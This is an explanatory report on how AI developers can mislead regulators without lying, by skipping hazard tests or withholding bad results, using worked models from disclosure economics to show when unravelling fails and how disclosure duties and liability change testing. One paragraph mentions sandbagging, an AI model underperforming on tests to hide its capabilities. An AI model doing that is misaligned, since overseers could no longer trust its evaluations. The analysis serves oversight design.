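# Strategic non-testing and selective non-disclosure by AI developers

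## How can a developer mislead an overseer without saying anything false?

Companies that build AI models run hazard evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful. The company usually chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. Regulators, auditors, customers and the public then decide how far to trust the model, often with little other evidence. Strategic non-testing means leaving a question unexamined because the answer might hurt the company. Selective non-disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones. A company can do both without making a false statement, so a rule that forbids only false statements would not prevent either practice.

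Economists have studied this kind of behaviour since the early 1980s, mostly between sellers and buyers. Here the two parties are a developer, which can test an AI model and wants to release it, and an overseer, meaning whoever acts on beliefs about the model's safety. This pairing fits the original theory. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) introduced what he called games of persuasion between an interested party and a decision maker, and his examples include a regulated firm and its regulator as well as a salesman and a customer.

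A developer can influence what the overseer believes in four ways: it can lie, run a test and withhold the result, choose a test that the model would probably pass whether or not the model is safe, or run no test.

A developer can deceive an overseer without lying. Under the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying means telling someone else something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. A developer that stays silent does not lie, because it makes no statement, and neither does one that truthfully reports an easy test, because it believes what it says. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts true but misleading statements as deception, along with deliberately withholding information when the other person draws a false conclusion as a result. In game theory, Sobel (2019), in *Lying and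 Deception in Games*, also says that deception does not require lying. The published text of *Lying and deception in games* defines a message as deceptive if it leads to beliefs farther from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent.

A developer that withholds a bad result deceives the overseer on either account of deception. A developer that never ran the test is harder to classify, because it has no result to disclose and arguably could not have said anything that would have brought the overseer closer to the truth. The usual terms for dishonesty describe non-testing poorly, even when the overseer ends up with the same mistaken belief.

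An overseer's ability to catch a misleading developer depends on which of three facts it can check: whether the developer ran a test, which test it ran, and what the test showed.

| What the developer does | What the overseer must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Lies | The fact that the lie is about, most often what the test showed |
| Withholds a result | Whether the developer ran a test; to learn the content as well, what the test showed |
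| Chooses an easy test | Which test the developer ran |
| Runs no test | Whether the developer ran a test |

Most overseers can check only some of the facts about a developer's testing, which this report calls limited verification. A developer can prove that it ran a test by producing the output, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it did not run one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before going on the job market. If the journal invites a revision, the student tells employers. If the journal rejects the paper, the student may say nothing, and employers cannot tell the rejection from a paper that is still under review or was never submitted. When someone in this position stays silent, the market does not know whether there was a result or which test the person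 took.

Sandbagging is a separate problem, in which the AI model itself, rather than the developer, hides what it can do by underperforming on a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse this case and argue that tests may stop being informative once AI systems can recognise them and respond strategically. A developer could then test thoroughly and report everything, yet still give the overseer a wrong result. In the theory below, test results are always accurate, and the overseer is unsure only whether the developer has obtained one and will disclose it.

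### The running example and its terms

If a model is safe with probability 0.7, then of every 1,000 models that look like it from the outside, 700 are safe and 300 are not, and nobody can tell which without testing. The overseer's prior is 0.7, the probability of safety it assigns before it sees the developer report anything or stay silent. The probability it assigns afterwards is the posterior. The overseer calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule, which here means counting all the models whose developers would have behaved in the way it observed and finding what share of them are safe.

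The overseer permits release only if its posterior probability that the model is safe reaches a release threshold, which is 0.5 for most of this section. The developer wants release above everything else, but it also gains a little from each further rise in confidence, because customers and investors act on the model's reputation too.

In this theory, the results are hard evidence, which the developer can withhold but cannot forge. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places most theories of communication between two extremes. At one extreme, which begins with Milgrom and Grossman in 1981, people can withhold information but cannot lie. At the other, called cheap talk, they can say anything at no direct cost. Whether a statement counts as hard evidence depends largely on how specific it is. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure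 about Product Quality*, contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight, which any third party can check on a scale, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify the doctor's claim, because nobody knows exactly what "best" means. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while a score on a named test, with the outputs attached, is closer to the diamond's weight. A developer can also make its results believable by having a reputable independent body attest to them, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) suppose a firm does in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

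An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that fit together. Milgrom's definition has three parts, which carry over directly. The overseer does what is best for it given what it believes after each possible report. The developer sends whichever truthful report serves it best, given how the overseer will respond. The overseer's beliefs follow from the developer's actual strategy, so it takes the developer's motives into account when it reads a report. Milgrom also requires the overseer to respond sensibly to every possible report, even one it did not expect. Without that requirement, there is an odd equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every report and the developer therefore sends only empty ones. Each is responding optimally to the other, but only because the overseer has resolved to disregard even precise and relevant facts.

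### Why silence fails when the overseer knows there is a result

Suppose the overseer knows that the developer has run an evaluation and has the result. The evaluation has four equally likely outcomes, which put the probability that the model is safe at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. These average to 0.7, which must equal the prior probability of safety if that prior was right.

If developers always stayed silent, silence would carry no information and the overseer's estimate would stay at 0.7. But developers with a result of 1.0 or 0.8 would do better to publish, so they do. Silence now comes only from developers with 0.6 or 0.4, and the overseer's estimate after silence drops to 0.5. The developer with 0.6 is then better off publishing too. Only the developer with 0.4 stays silent, and the overseer, knowing this, infers 0.4 from silence, so every result is revealed. Economists call this argument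 unravelling.

Vague statements unravel in the same way, because buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has said. In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes that hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. He knows the number and may not lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller anticipates this and tells the whole truth. Similarly, if a developer announces that its tests put the probability of safety at 0.6 or higher, the overseer will conclude that the tests put it at exactly 0.6.

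Grossman was particularly interested in sellers without competitors. Where rivals can enter freely, it is fairly obvious that sellers will disclose, because good sellers will always want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He showed that a monopolist has to disclose too, because the buyer's suspicion puts pressure on it as competition would. The argument is relevant to AI because a developer may be the only party with access to an unreleased model.

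Milgrom's proof is shorter. A developer can always reveal its exact result, so in equilibrium the overseer never thinks worse of a developer than its result warrants. The overseer's beliefs, averaged over all possible cases, must also equal the prior. If the overseer thought too well of some developers and too poorly of none, that average would be too high. The overseer must therefore believe exactly what each developer's result warrants, which is the same outcome as full disclosure. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

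The result depends on several conditions, and two of them deserve attention before the one that matters most.

The pressure to disclose depends on the developer's reward rising with each improvement in the overseer's belief. Grossman's seller gets a higher price for better apparent quality, and Milgrom's salesman earns a commission that grows with the amount sold. Suppose instead that the developer cared only about release. With a prior of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, there would then be an equilibrium in which no developer publishes anything. The overseer expects silence from everyone, learns nothing from it, stays at 0.7 and permits release. Even a developer with a perfect result would gain nothing by publishing it. The small extra reward for confidence in the running example removes this equilibrium, because it gives a developer with good news a reason to publish even when release is already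 certain. Where an overseer gives only a yes or no, and nobody else is paying attention, the pressure to disclose is weaker than the apple-box example suggests.

The overseer also has to be able to take in everything the developer could show it. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The same situation can arise when a developer has forty evaluation results and the overseer has time to read ten, even if the developer is open about the number of tests. The overseer corrects for the selection but cannot recover the thirty results it did not read.

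### Why unravelling stops when there may be no result

The most important condition is that the overseer knows a result exists. Milgrom was explicit that the buyer in his account can verify both the product data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect any concealment. He suggested that one could drop this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not explore the idea.

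When there is some chance that a manager has no information, managers with bad news stay silent and pass for the uninformed, as DeMarzo and colleagues summarise the result. Researchers credit this result to two accounting papers. Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as their annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, examined investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

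Suppose now that the evaluation in the running example is conclusive, so that a result settles whether the model is safe. The developer has a result with probability *x*, whether or not the model is safe. The overseer knows *x* but cannot see whether this developer has a result. The developer publishes a result if it shows that the model is safe and withholds it otherwise.

Take *x* = 0.5 and the 1,000 models from before. Half of the developers have results. Of these, 350 have found their models safe and say so, and 150 have found them unsafe and say nothing. The other 500 developers have no result, and among their models 350 are safe and 150 unsafe. The overseer therefore meets 650 silent developers, of whom 350 have safe models. Its posterior after silence is 350/650, or about 0.54. For any *x*, the safe models among the silent make up a share 0.7(1 − *x*) of all models, and the unsafe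 ones make up 0.3, because no developer ever announces that its model is unsafe. The posterior is therefore

0.7(1 − *x*) / (1 − 0.7*x*).

This equals the prior of 0.7 at *x* = 0, falls to 0.19 at *x* = 0.9, and reaches zero at *x* = 1, where unravelling is complete. An overseer that is 90 per cent sure the developer has looked will therefore treat silence nearly as harshly as one that is certain.

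With a release threshold of 0.5, a developer that stays silent still gets its model released as long as *x* is at most 4/7, or about 0.57. The table shows the consequences for 1,000 models. For comparison, it includes an overseer that can force developers to publish every result they hold, and so can correctly take silence to mean that a developer has no result.

| Probability *x* that the developer has a result | Posterior after silence | Released when disclosure is voluntary (of these, unsafe) | Released when developers must publish every result (of these, unsafe) |
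|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1,000 (300) | 1,000 (300) |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 1,000 (300) | 925 (225) |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1,000 (300) | 850 (150) |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 420 (0) | 820 (120) |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 630 (0) | 730 (30) |
| 1 | 0 | 700 (0) | 700 (0) |

When *x* is below 4/7, developers benefit from being free to stay silent. At *x* = 0.5, every model is released, including 150 that their own developers know to be unsafe. Just above 4/7, that freedom hurts developers because the overseer refuses all who stay silent. At *x* = 0.6, those refused include 400 that have nothing to hide. A developer that doesn't yet know its result would then be better off if it could commit to publishing everything, since its probability of release would be 0.82 instead of 0.42. This comparison holds *x* fixed, but a developer that must publish all its results may choose to test less.

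Results are rarely conclusive in practice, and when they are graded, developers withhold those below a cut-off. In the earlier example, the four outcomes were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability that the developer has a result is 0.5, the overseer's belief after silence settles at 0.63, and developers withhold both 0.6 and 0.4. If that probability is 0.9, the belief settles at 0.49, and only a developer with 0.4 has a reason to withhold it. A developer that is more likely to have a result thus conceals a smaller range of results, because the overseer is less willing to attribute its silence to ignorance.

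The cut-off also explains a pattern that Jung and Kwon point out. Suppose outsiders find bad news of their own, and this pulls the belief after silence below 0.6. A developer that has been withholding a result of 0.6 now wants to publish it, to show that matters are less bad than people fear. The timing shows that it must have had the result while it was silent. An overseer can therefore learn something about past withholding by watching what a developer publishes after an incident, though this exposes only middling results and leaves the worst ones hidden.

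A developer with a bad test result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result for any of several innocent reasons. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. He discloses a result that shows high quality but withholds one that shows low quality, so buyers cannot distinguish him from sellers whose tests were inconclusive. DeMarzo and colleagues add the case of tests that are too costly or infeasible to run. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of product risks, the firm may simply not have investigated, and they state explicitly that this is why Grossman's unravelling does not occur. An overseer of a silent AI developer must consider all of these explanations together, and *x* is what remains after allowing for them.

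Adding an opponent does not fully restore the unravelling argument. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must set the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. The two sides have opposite interests and can submit verifiable evidence, but the arbitrator cannot verify what either side knows, and Shin concludes that the unravelling argument then "has no force". In the equilibria that Shin describes, the arbitrator instead follows a fairly simple rule that depends on how well informed each side is likely to be. An overseer following a similar rule would judge a developer's silence by its capacity to have run the test. A large company with a dedicated evaluation team has a high *x* and deserves little benefit of the doubt, while a small one without the staff or computing power to run the test deserves more.

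This reasoning is demanding because the overseer needs a decent estimate of *x* and must remember to apply it to a missing report. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people actually do this. For now, we assume the overseer does it perfectly, which is the assumption least favourable to a developer that wants to hide something.

### Not fooled on average, and still worse off

An overseer that reasons this way cannot be wrong on average. At *x* = 0.5, it has a 0.35 probability of seeing a published good result, which raises its belief that the model is safe to 1, and a 0.65 probability of seeing silence, which lowers that belief to 0.54. The average belief is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.54 = 0.7, the same as the prior. This holds for any value of *x* and any disclosure strategy that the overseer correctly anticipates, because each posterior is the share of safe models within a group, and the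 groups together make up all 1,000 models.

Selective silence shifts the overseer's confidence from developers that have no result to developers that are hiding a bad one. If developers had to publish everything, the overseer would have zero confidence in the models of the 150 developers with bad results and 0.7 in those of the 500 with no result. When the 150 stay silent, its confidence in both groups' models is 0.54. The 150 together gain as much as the 500 together lose, about 81 models' worth of confidence.

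A developer could expect no profit from skipping tests or withholding results if its reward were strictly proportional to the overseer's opinion of its system. DeMarzo and colleagues prove this for a seller who receives a price equal to the buyers' estimate of the asset's value. With a single available test, the average price equals the value everyone expected at the outset, however strategically the seller hides bad outcomes. If buyers can also see which test the seller takes, and testing costs money, the seller prefers not to test.

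But the developer gets nothing if the overseer's belief falls below the threshold for release, and nearly everything once it reaches the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how a party can exploit such a threshold. Bayes' rule fixes the average of the posteriors but not their spread, so the party can gain by changing the spread. In their example, a judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above, so with no evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses how to investigate. His best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it implicates 60, of whom 30 are guilty, so the judge believes each of the 60 is guilty with probability exactly 0.5 and convicts them all. She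 knows the other 40 are innocent. Her beliefs still average 0.3, and she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

The overseer's threshold matters just as much when a developer can only hide results, because a strict threshold gives the developer a reason to test. Suppose the overseer's prior is 0.7 and its threshold for release is 0.8. Without evidence, the overseer will refuse release. If the developer tests, gets a conclusive result with probability *x*, and publishes only good news, it obtains release with probability 0.7*x*. Otherwise, the overseer's belief falls below 0.7, which does the developer almost no harm because the overseer would have refused anyway.

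With the threshold at 0.5, the overseer is willing to permit release before it has seen any evidence, so the developer now has an incentive not to test. Suppose the overseer can observe whether the developer ran the test. A developer that tests must show a good result and obtains release with probability 0.7, whereas one that visibly does not test leaves the overseer at its prior and obtains release for certain. The developer therefore does not test, and 300 unsafe models in every 1,000 are released without it having made a false statement or hidden a result. The overseer could prevent this by refusing every untested model, but it would then have to reject models that it believes are safe with probability 0.7, well above its own threshold. A developer that doubts the overseer will follow through has little reason to start testing.

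## Why can a duty to disclose make a developer test less?

A law that requires developers to publish every test result is meant to prevent selective silence, but it can also lead them not to test. If the overseer can fully enforce the law, a developer that publishes nothing has no result, so the overseer's belief about its model stays at the prior of 0.7, just as it would if the overseer could observe testing. That is above the release threshold of 0.5, so a developer that cares only about release does not test, even when the test is free, and still complies fully with the law.

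At a threshold of 0.8, the same law does not reduce testing, because the overseer refuses every untested model and the developer has to test.

Now suppose there is no such law, the threshold is 0.5 again, and the overseer cannot see whether the developer has run the free test. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so testing cannot hurt it, and a good result brings the small extra reward for confidence. Every developer therefore tests. The overseer can work this out, so it takes silence to mean a bad result and refuses release.

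| Rule | Release threshold | Does the developer run a free test? | Models released per 1,000 (of these, unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish every result | 0.5 | No | 1,000 (300) |
| Duty to publish every result | 0.8 | Yes | 700 (0) |
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.5 | Yes | 700 (0) |
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.8 | Yes | 700 (0) |

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* for sellers who can test their products at no cost. They call it paradoxical that mandatory disclosure is the only case in which a seller will decline to test and disclose. In the example, the developer prefers the duty because its chance of release is 1 with the duty and 0.7 without it. A developer's support for a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that the law will constrain it.

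So far the developer has had nothing to lose from releasing an unsafe model. Suppose that release is worth 1 to it and that releasing a hazardous model costs it *D*, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own operations. Under the duty, with the threshold at 0.5, an untested release is worth 1 − 0.3*D* on average. Testing is worth 0.7, because the developer gets release in the good cases and nothing in the bad ones. It tests only if

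0.7 > 1 − 0.3*D*, that is, if *D* > 1.

This condition does not depend on the prior, because a test changes the outcome only when the model is hazardous, and in that case the developer gives up a release worth 1 and avoids a loss of *D*. The prior does matter if testing costs money. If a test costs 0.06, the developer will test only if 0.3(*D* − 1) exceeds 0.06, so *D* must be above 1.2. If only 5 per cent of models were hazardous, *D* would have to exceed 2.2. A developer will pay to test for an unlikely hazard only if it expects to bear a large loss when the hazard is real.

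### Why a developer cannot simply say that it did not test

Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that has not tested would like to say so, because the overseer would then put its model at 0.7 and permit release. But a developer with a bad result would say the same thing. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, models firms that may label a product "quality unknown" whether or not they know its quality. Golding observes that buyers will usually catch a firm that exaggerates a product's quality, but will rarely catch one that falsely claims not to know it, because the firm "can always maintain that it never performed the test".

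The difficulty also affects people who are telling the truth. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), if the market thought an asset's owner might take a test and he declines to pay for it, he cannot prove that he didn't take it.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that an independent auditor cannot feasibly certify that a firm has not tested, because the auditor cannot discover whether the firm has the information. They admit that this is in tension with their other assumption, that the state can detect such information well enough to enforce a duty to disclose. They defend the two assumptions by arguing that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions, which private auditors cannot do.

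This difference in powers is why a duty to disclose can make a developer test less. Without the duty, a developer gains little from not testing, because the overseer will not believe that it has no results. If the duty is enforced, the overseer can infer from the developer's silence that no result exists, so the developer can benefit from not having one.

### When testing costs money

A developer that must pay for its tests needs a reason to run them. As Polinsky and Shavell summarise them, Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, and Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, both made the point that parties have more incentive to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it. A test is worth more to a party that can withhold a bad result.

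A greater incentive to test does not guarantee that developers will test. Suppose a test costs the developer 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, disclosure is voluntary and there is no loss from hazardous releases. If the overseer expects every developer to test, it refuses those that stay silent. Testing is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and not testing is worth nothing, so developers test. If the overseer expects nobody to test, it permits silent developers to release. Testing would then add only a little confidence, which is not worth the 0.1 cost, so developers do not test. Both expectations are therefore self-fulfilling. Golding also finds many equilibrium levels of testing when tests are costly. Under a duty to disclose, only the outcome without testing remains, because the overseer has no reason to suspect a silent developer of hiding anything.

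A developer can also test too much when silence would lead to refusal. For an overseer with a threshold of 0.5, an unsafe release is as bad as a safe one is good. If a safe release is worth 1 to the overseer, releasing an untested model is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and releasing only models that pass is worth 0.7. The test is therefore worth 0.3 to the overseer, but the developer would pay up to 0.7 for it. Under the duty, the same developer would pay to avoid the test, so neither rule matches its incentive to the test's value to the overseer.

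Shavell's main result is that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend more on information than it is worth to society. He distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (Schweizer, 2013) cites an example of foreknowledge from Cicero, in which a merchant shipping grain to Rhodes during a famine knows that other ships are on their way. He gets a better price if he keeps quiet, but his knowledge does not add to the supply of grain. A hazard evaluation that could stop an unsafe release has social value, so the case for spending money on it is much stronger.

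Golding's finding that firms never test too little, and may test too much, has a similar explanation. Each firm in his model sells one unit whatever its quality, so a test result changes the price but does not stop a bad purchase. Matthews and Postlewaite show that buyers may even prefer to stay uninformed if firms can learn quality only after deciding what to produce, and if buyers value money more when they own a better product. A buyer who knows the quality pays more for the better product, and so has less money left when he values money most. Neither argument applies easily to a test that decides whether a product goes on sale.

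Shavell also concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, or they will not look for useful information at all. A developer resembles a seller, but Shavell's conclusion about sellers depends on what they can charge. As Schweizer explains, Shavell's informed party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can charge whatever the good is worth to the other side. If such a seller has to disclose, the price rises and falls with the test result, and the seller's gain from testing matches society's. A developer whose reward is permission to release gets almost the same reward whether its model is believed safe with probability 0.7 or 0.95, so it has no comparable reason to find out which kind of model it has.

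### What silence is worth to a firm

Polinsky and Shavell worked out the comparison for a market in which buyers bear the risk. Many firms each sell a different product, which causes its buyers an expected harm *h*. A firm initially knows only how harm varies across products, but it can learn *h* for its own product by paying a cost *k*, which differs between firms and which buyers cannot observe. Buyers differ in how much they value the product, and each buys if that value is at least the price plus the harm he expects. The firm sets its price to maximise profit. The profit it can make when buyers expect a harm of *h* is π(*h*), which falls as *h* rises.

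Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has learned *h* earns π(*h*), and one that has not earns π(E[*h*]), where E[*h*] is the average harm. The value of the information to the firm is the difference between what it expects to earn with a test and without one:

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]).

Free testing raises the firm's average profit, even though the firm must publish bad news. After each result, the firm could change its price to offset the change in expected harm. It would then sell the same quantity and earn the same on average as if it had never tested. It can usually find a better price than that, so it gains from testing. A firm in this market would therefore run free tests under either rule. The developer in the running example loses from testing under the duty because it cannot cut its price after a bad result. The overseer refuses release, and the developer gets nothing. Whether a developer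 avoids free tests entirely thus depends on how its reward is structured, and a yes-or-no release decision is particularly likely to make it do so.

Under voluntary disclosure, firms again withhold results on the wrong side of a cut-off. Here the cut-off is *m*, the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm, and a firm that knows its *h* publishes only if *h* is below *m*. If a share *q* of silent firms are ignorant, then *m* must satisfy

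*m* = *q*E[*h*] + (1 − *q*)E[*h* | *h* ≥ *m*],

where the last term is the average harm among firms with results bad enough to hide. Because of these firms, *m* is higher than E[*h*]. The value of information is now

E[max(π(*h*), π(*m*))] − π(*m*).

Testing is worth more to a firm without the duty than with it. A firm that gets bad news can withhold it and earn π(*m*) instead of disclosing it and earning less. A firm that does not test earns π(*m*) instead of π(E[*h*]), because buyers suspect it of hiding bad news. More firms will therefore pay the cost *k* to test, and some of them will publish good news that nobody would otherwise have had.

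### When the extra testing is worth having

Farrell and Shavell did not show that the additional testing could make society better off. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this benefit needs to be proved, because firms will withhold many of the additional results. They give two numerical examples with opposite outcomes.

In both, 90 per cent of buyers value the product at 5 and the other 10 per cent value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, production is free, and a test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. The two differ only in the probability of each level of harm. The figures below are per potential buyer, and welfare is net of testing costs.

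| | Harm is 4 with probability 0.8 | Harm is 4 with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm under mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm under voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test under mandatory disclosure | Half | None |
| Firms that test under voluntary disclosure | Half | Half |
| Welfare under mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
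| Welfare under voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When most products are fairly safe, the same firms test whether or not they must disclose what they find, so allowing silence does not lead to more testing. The duty still protects buyers, because without it firms that discover a harm of 6 say nothing, and buyers who value the product at 5 keep buying it at a loss.

When most products are dangerous, the average harm is 5.5, so buyers who value the product at 5 avoid an untested one. Under a duty to disclose, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm and costs at least 0.2, so no firm tests. If firms may withhold results, the value of a test rises to 0.218. Half of the increase comes from being able to hide bad results and half from buyers' suspicion of untested products. Firms whose tests cost less than this now run them. A quarter of these firms find that the harm is only 4, and buyers who had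 stayed away can then buy their products.

Voluntary disclosure produces only slightly more welfare here, and only because the cheaper test costs 0.2. If it cost 0.15, those firms would test under either rule, and if it cost 0.25, they would test under neither, so in both cases welfare would be the same with or without the duty. Polinsky and Shavell say that they could not find an appealing general condition for when each rule is better. Their example proves that a duty to disclose can do net harm, but gives no reason to expect that it usually does.

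The example also has limited implications for hazard evaluations, because society's gain comes from more people learning that a safe product is safe. Firms that discover a harm of 6 don't disclose it, which does no damage in this example because the buyers who ought to stay away were already doing so. An overseer worried mainly about unsafe releases therefore gains less from the extra testing than one worried about refusing safe models. To benefit, the first overseer would have to refuse release when a developer stays silent.

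A duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could dictate exactly what firms must test. Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators lack the knowledge to do this well. For instance, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Where the government cannot prescribe enough testing, voluntary disclosure can indirectly subsidize it. Some subsidy is often appropriate because firms keep only part of the benefit of what they learn. If demand is linear, information is worth exactly half as much to a firm under mandatory disclosure as to society.

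### Whose information it is

Schweizer questions the general claim that freedom to stay silent encourages investigation. He replaces the take-it-or-leave-it offer with bargaining in which both sides may have some power. One party can pay to raise its chance of learning the facts before the two negotiate. If it must disclose what it learns, the parties share the resulting gain in fixed proportions. The investigating party bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it investigates too little, which economists call a hold-up problem.

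Voluntary disclosure does not always give a stronger incentive to investigate than a duty to disclose. Schweizer finds that the ranking depends on which party the information concerns, at least where the two would not trade without the information. If it concerns the investigator's own costs or benefits, voluntary disclosure gives the stronger incentive, though still a weaker one than society would want. If it concerns only the other party, the duty gives the stronger incentive. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, reports the same reversal.

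A developer investigating a hazard that would mainly hurt other people is close to the case in which a duty to disclose does better than voluntary disclosure. But that result requires that the parties would not "trade" without information, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.8, where the overseer would refuse an untested model. There, under either rule, a developer has no chance of release without a test and a 0.7 chance with one, so the duty doesn't reduce testing. (Schweizer's proof allows for such ties.) At a threshold of 0.5, the parties would trade without information, and Schweizer says the comparison is then ambiguous unless the investigating party has all the bargaining power. If it does, voluntary disclosure gives at least as strong an incentive to investigate as the duty. His results therefore offer little reassurance at the 0.5 threshold, where the duty reduces testing in the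 running example.

Developers may also have a fair idea of their results before they test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers about their assets even before investigating. Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers in such cases would infer a higher than average harm from a decision not to test, even under a duty to disclose.

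Suppose half of all developers privately put their model's chance of being safe at 0.9, the other half put it at 0.5, and the overseer's threshold for permitting release is 0.6. If the overseer expects nobody to test, it estimates that an untested model has a 0.7 chance of being safe and permits release, so nobody tests. If it expects confident developers to test, it lowers that estimate to 0.5 and refuses release, which gives both kinds of developer a reason to test. Developers can therefore still test widely under a duty to disclose, provided that the overseer treats a failure to test as suspicious and refuses release because of it.

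### How liability changes the decision to test

The loss *D* depends partly on who pays when a product causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare two legal rules. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was.

Under a negligence rule, their earlier conclusions still hold. Courts in the model set the standard of care at the level that minimises the combined cost of precautions and expected harm. Firms meet the standard because that is cheaper than being liable, so they never pay damages. Buyers still bear the remaining risk, and firms have the same reasons as before to test or not to test. For the developer in the running example, liability therefore adds nothing to *D*.

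That conclusion depends on what counts as care. Polinsky and Shavell mean care in manufacturing, and they assume that the firm chooses it before learning *h*. If a court treated skipping a hazard evaluation as negligent in itself, a developer that released an untested model could owe damages, and a large enough *D* would make it test. The timing assumption also matters, because a developer that could use a bad result to repair its model would have another reason to test. Golding finds that compulsory testing gives firms an incentive to improve their products, and that it raises welfare only if the improvement is worth more than the tests cost.

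In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome under strict liability. Buyers expect full compensation for any harm, so they do not care how dangerous the product is, and the firm gains nothing by hiding the danger. The information is still useful to the firm because it has to pay for the harm. If it learns that a product is dangerous, it raises the price and sells less, even if it never publishes the finding. The incentive to test may still be higher or lower than is best for society, though Polinsky and Shavell expect it to be too low.

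The running example behaves similarly when *D* exceeds 1. A developer that finds its model hazardous then does not want to release it, whether or not it has a duty to publish the result. But *D* exceeds 1 only if the developer expects to pay for enough of the damage. Suppose a hazardous release does damage worth five times what release is worth to the developer. If the developer expects to pay full compensation, *D* is 5 and it tests. If it expects to pay for only 15 per cent of the damage, *D* is 0.75 and, under the duty, with a threshold of 0.5, it does not test.

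Compensation could fall short because victims may be unable to show which model harmed them, or may never sue, and because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns. The largest harms, which an overseer most wants developers to look for, are also the most likely to exceed what a developer can pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the victims are also the firm's customers, who buy less of a product they think will hurt them. If the harm falls on bystanders whom the law does not compensate, neither damages nor lost sales give the developer much reason to investigate.

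The two disclosure rules also stop being equivalent when users can protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that is safer with meals. Full compensation would make users careless, so the law would need to deny damages to those who failed to take proper precautions. The firm would then have a reason to publish even bad news, since users who know about the risk can reduce the harm the firm must pay for.

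Liability that depends on what the developer knew has the opposite effect. Suppose the overseer lets silent developers release their models, and a developer owes *D* only if it knew of the hazard and concealed it. A developer that never tests can release its model and owes nothing, so its expected reward is 1. A developer that tests and hides any bad result expects 1 − 0.3*D*. If *D* is above 1, a developer that tests does better to abandon a hazardous model, which leaves it with an expected reward of 0.7. Apart from the small benefit of a good result to its reputation, the developer does better by not testing, however severe the penalty for concealment. Polinsky and Shavell list liability for non-disclosure, along with disclosure requirements, among the things that discourage firms from acquiring information about risk.

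## What does a developer leave unexamined when nobody sees how it investigates?

So far the developer has had a single test that settled whether its model was safe, and has had to decide only whether to run it and whether to publish the result. A real hazard evaluation involves many more decisions, such as how many ways to try to draw out a dangerous behaviour and when to stop trying, and the overseer may see none of them. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) examines what a party in this position chooses to find out when it can misreport its findings only to a limited extent. Under conditions set out below, the developer reveals everything it has learnt and influences the overseer only through what it decides not to learn. An earlier version of the paper (Escudé, 2024) calls this remaining "selectively ignorant".

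For most of this section the release threshold is 0.8, so the developer needs evidence to get release.

### The best a developer could do with a public test

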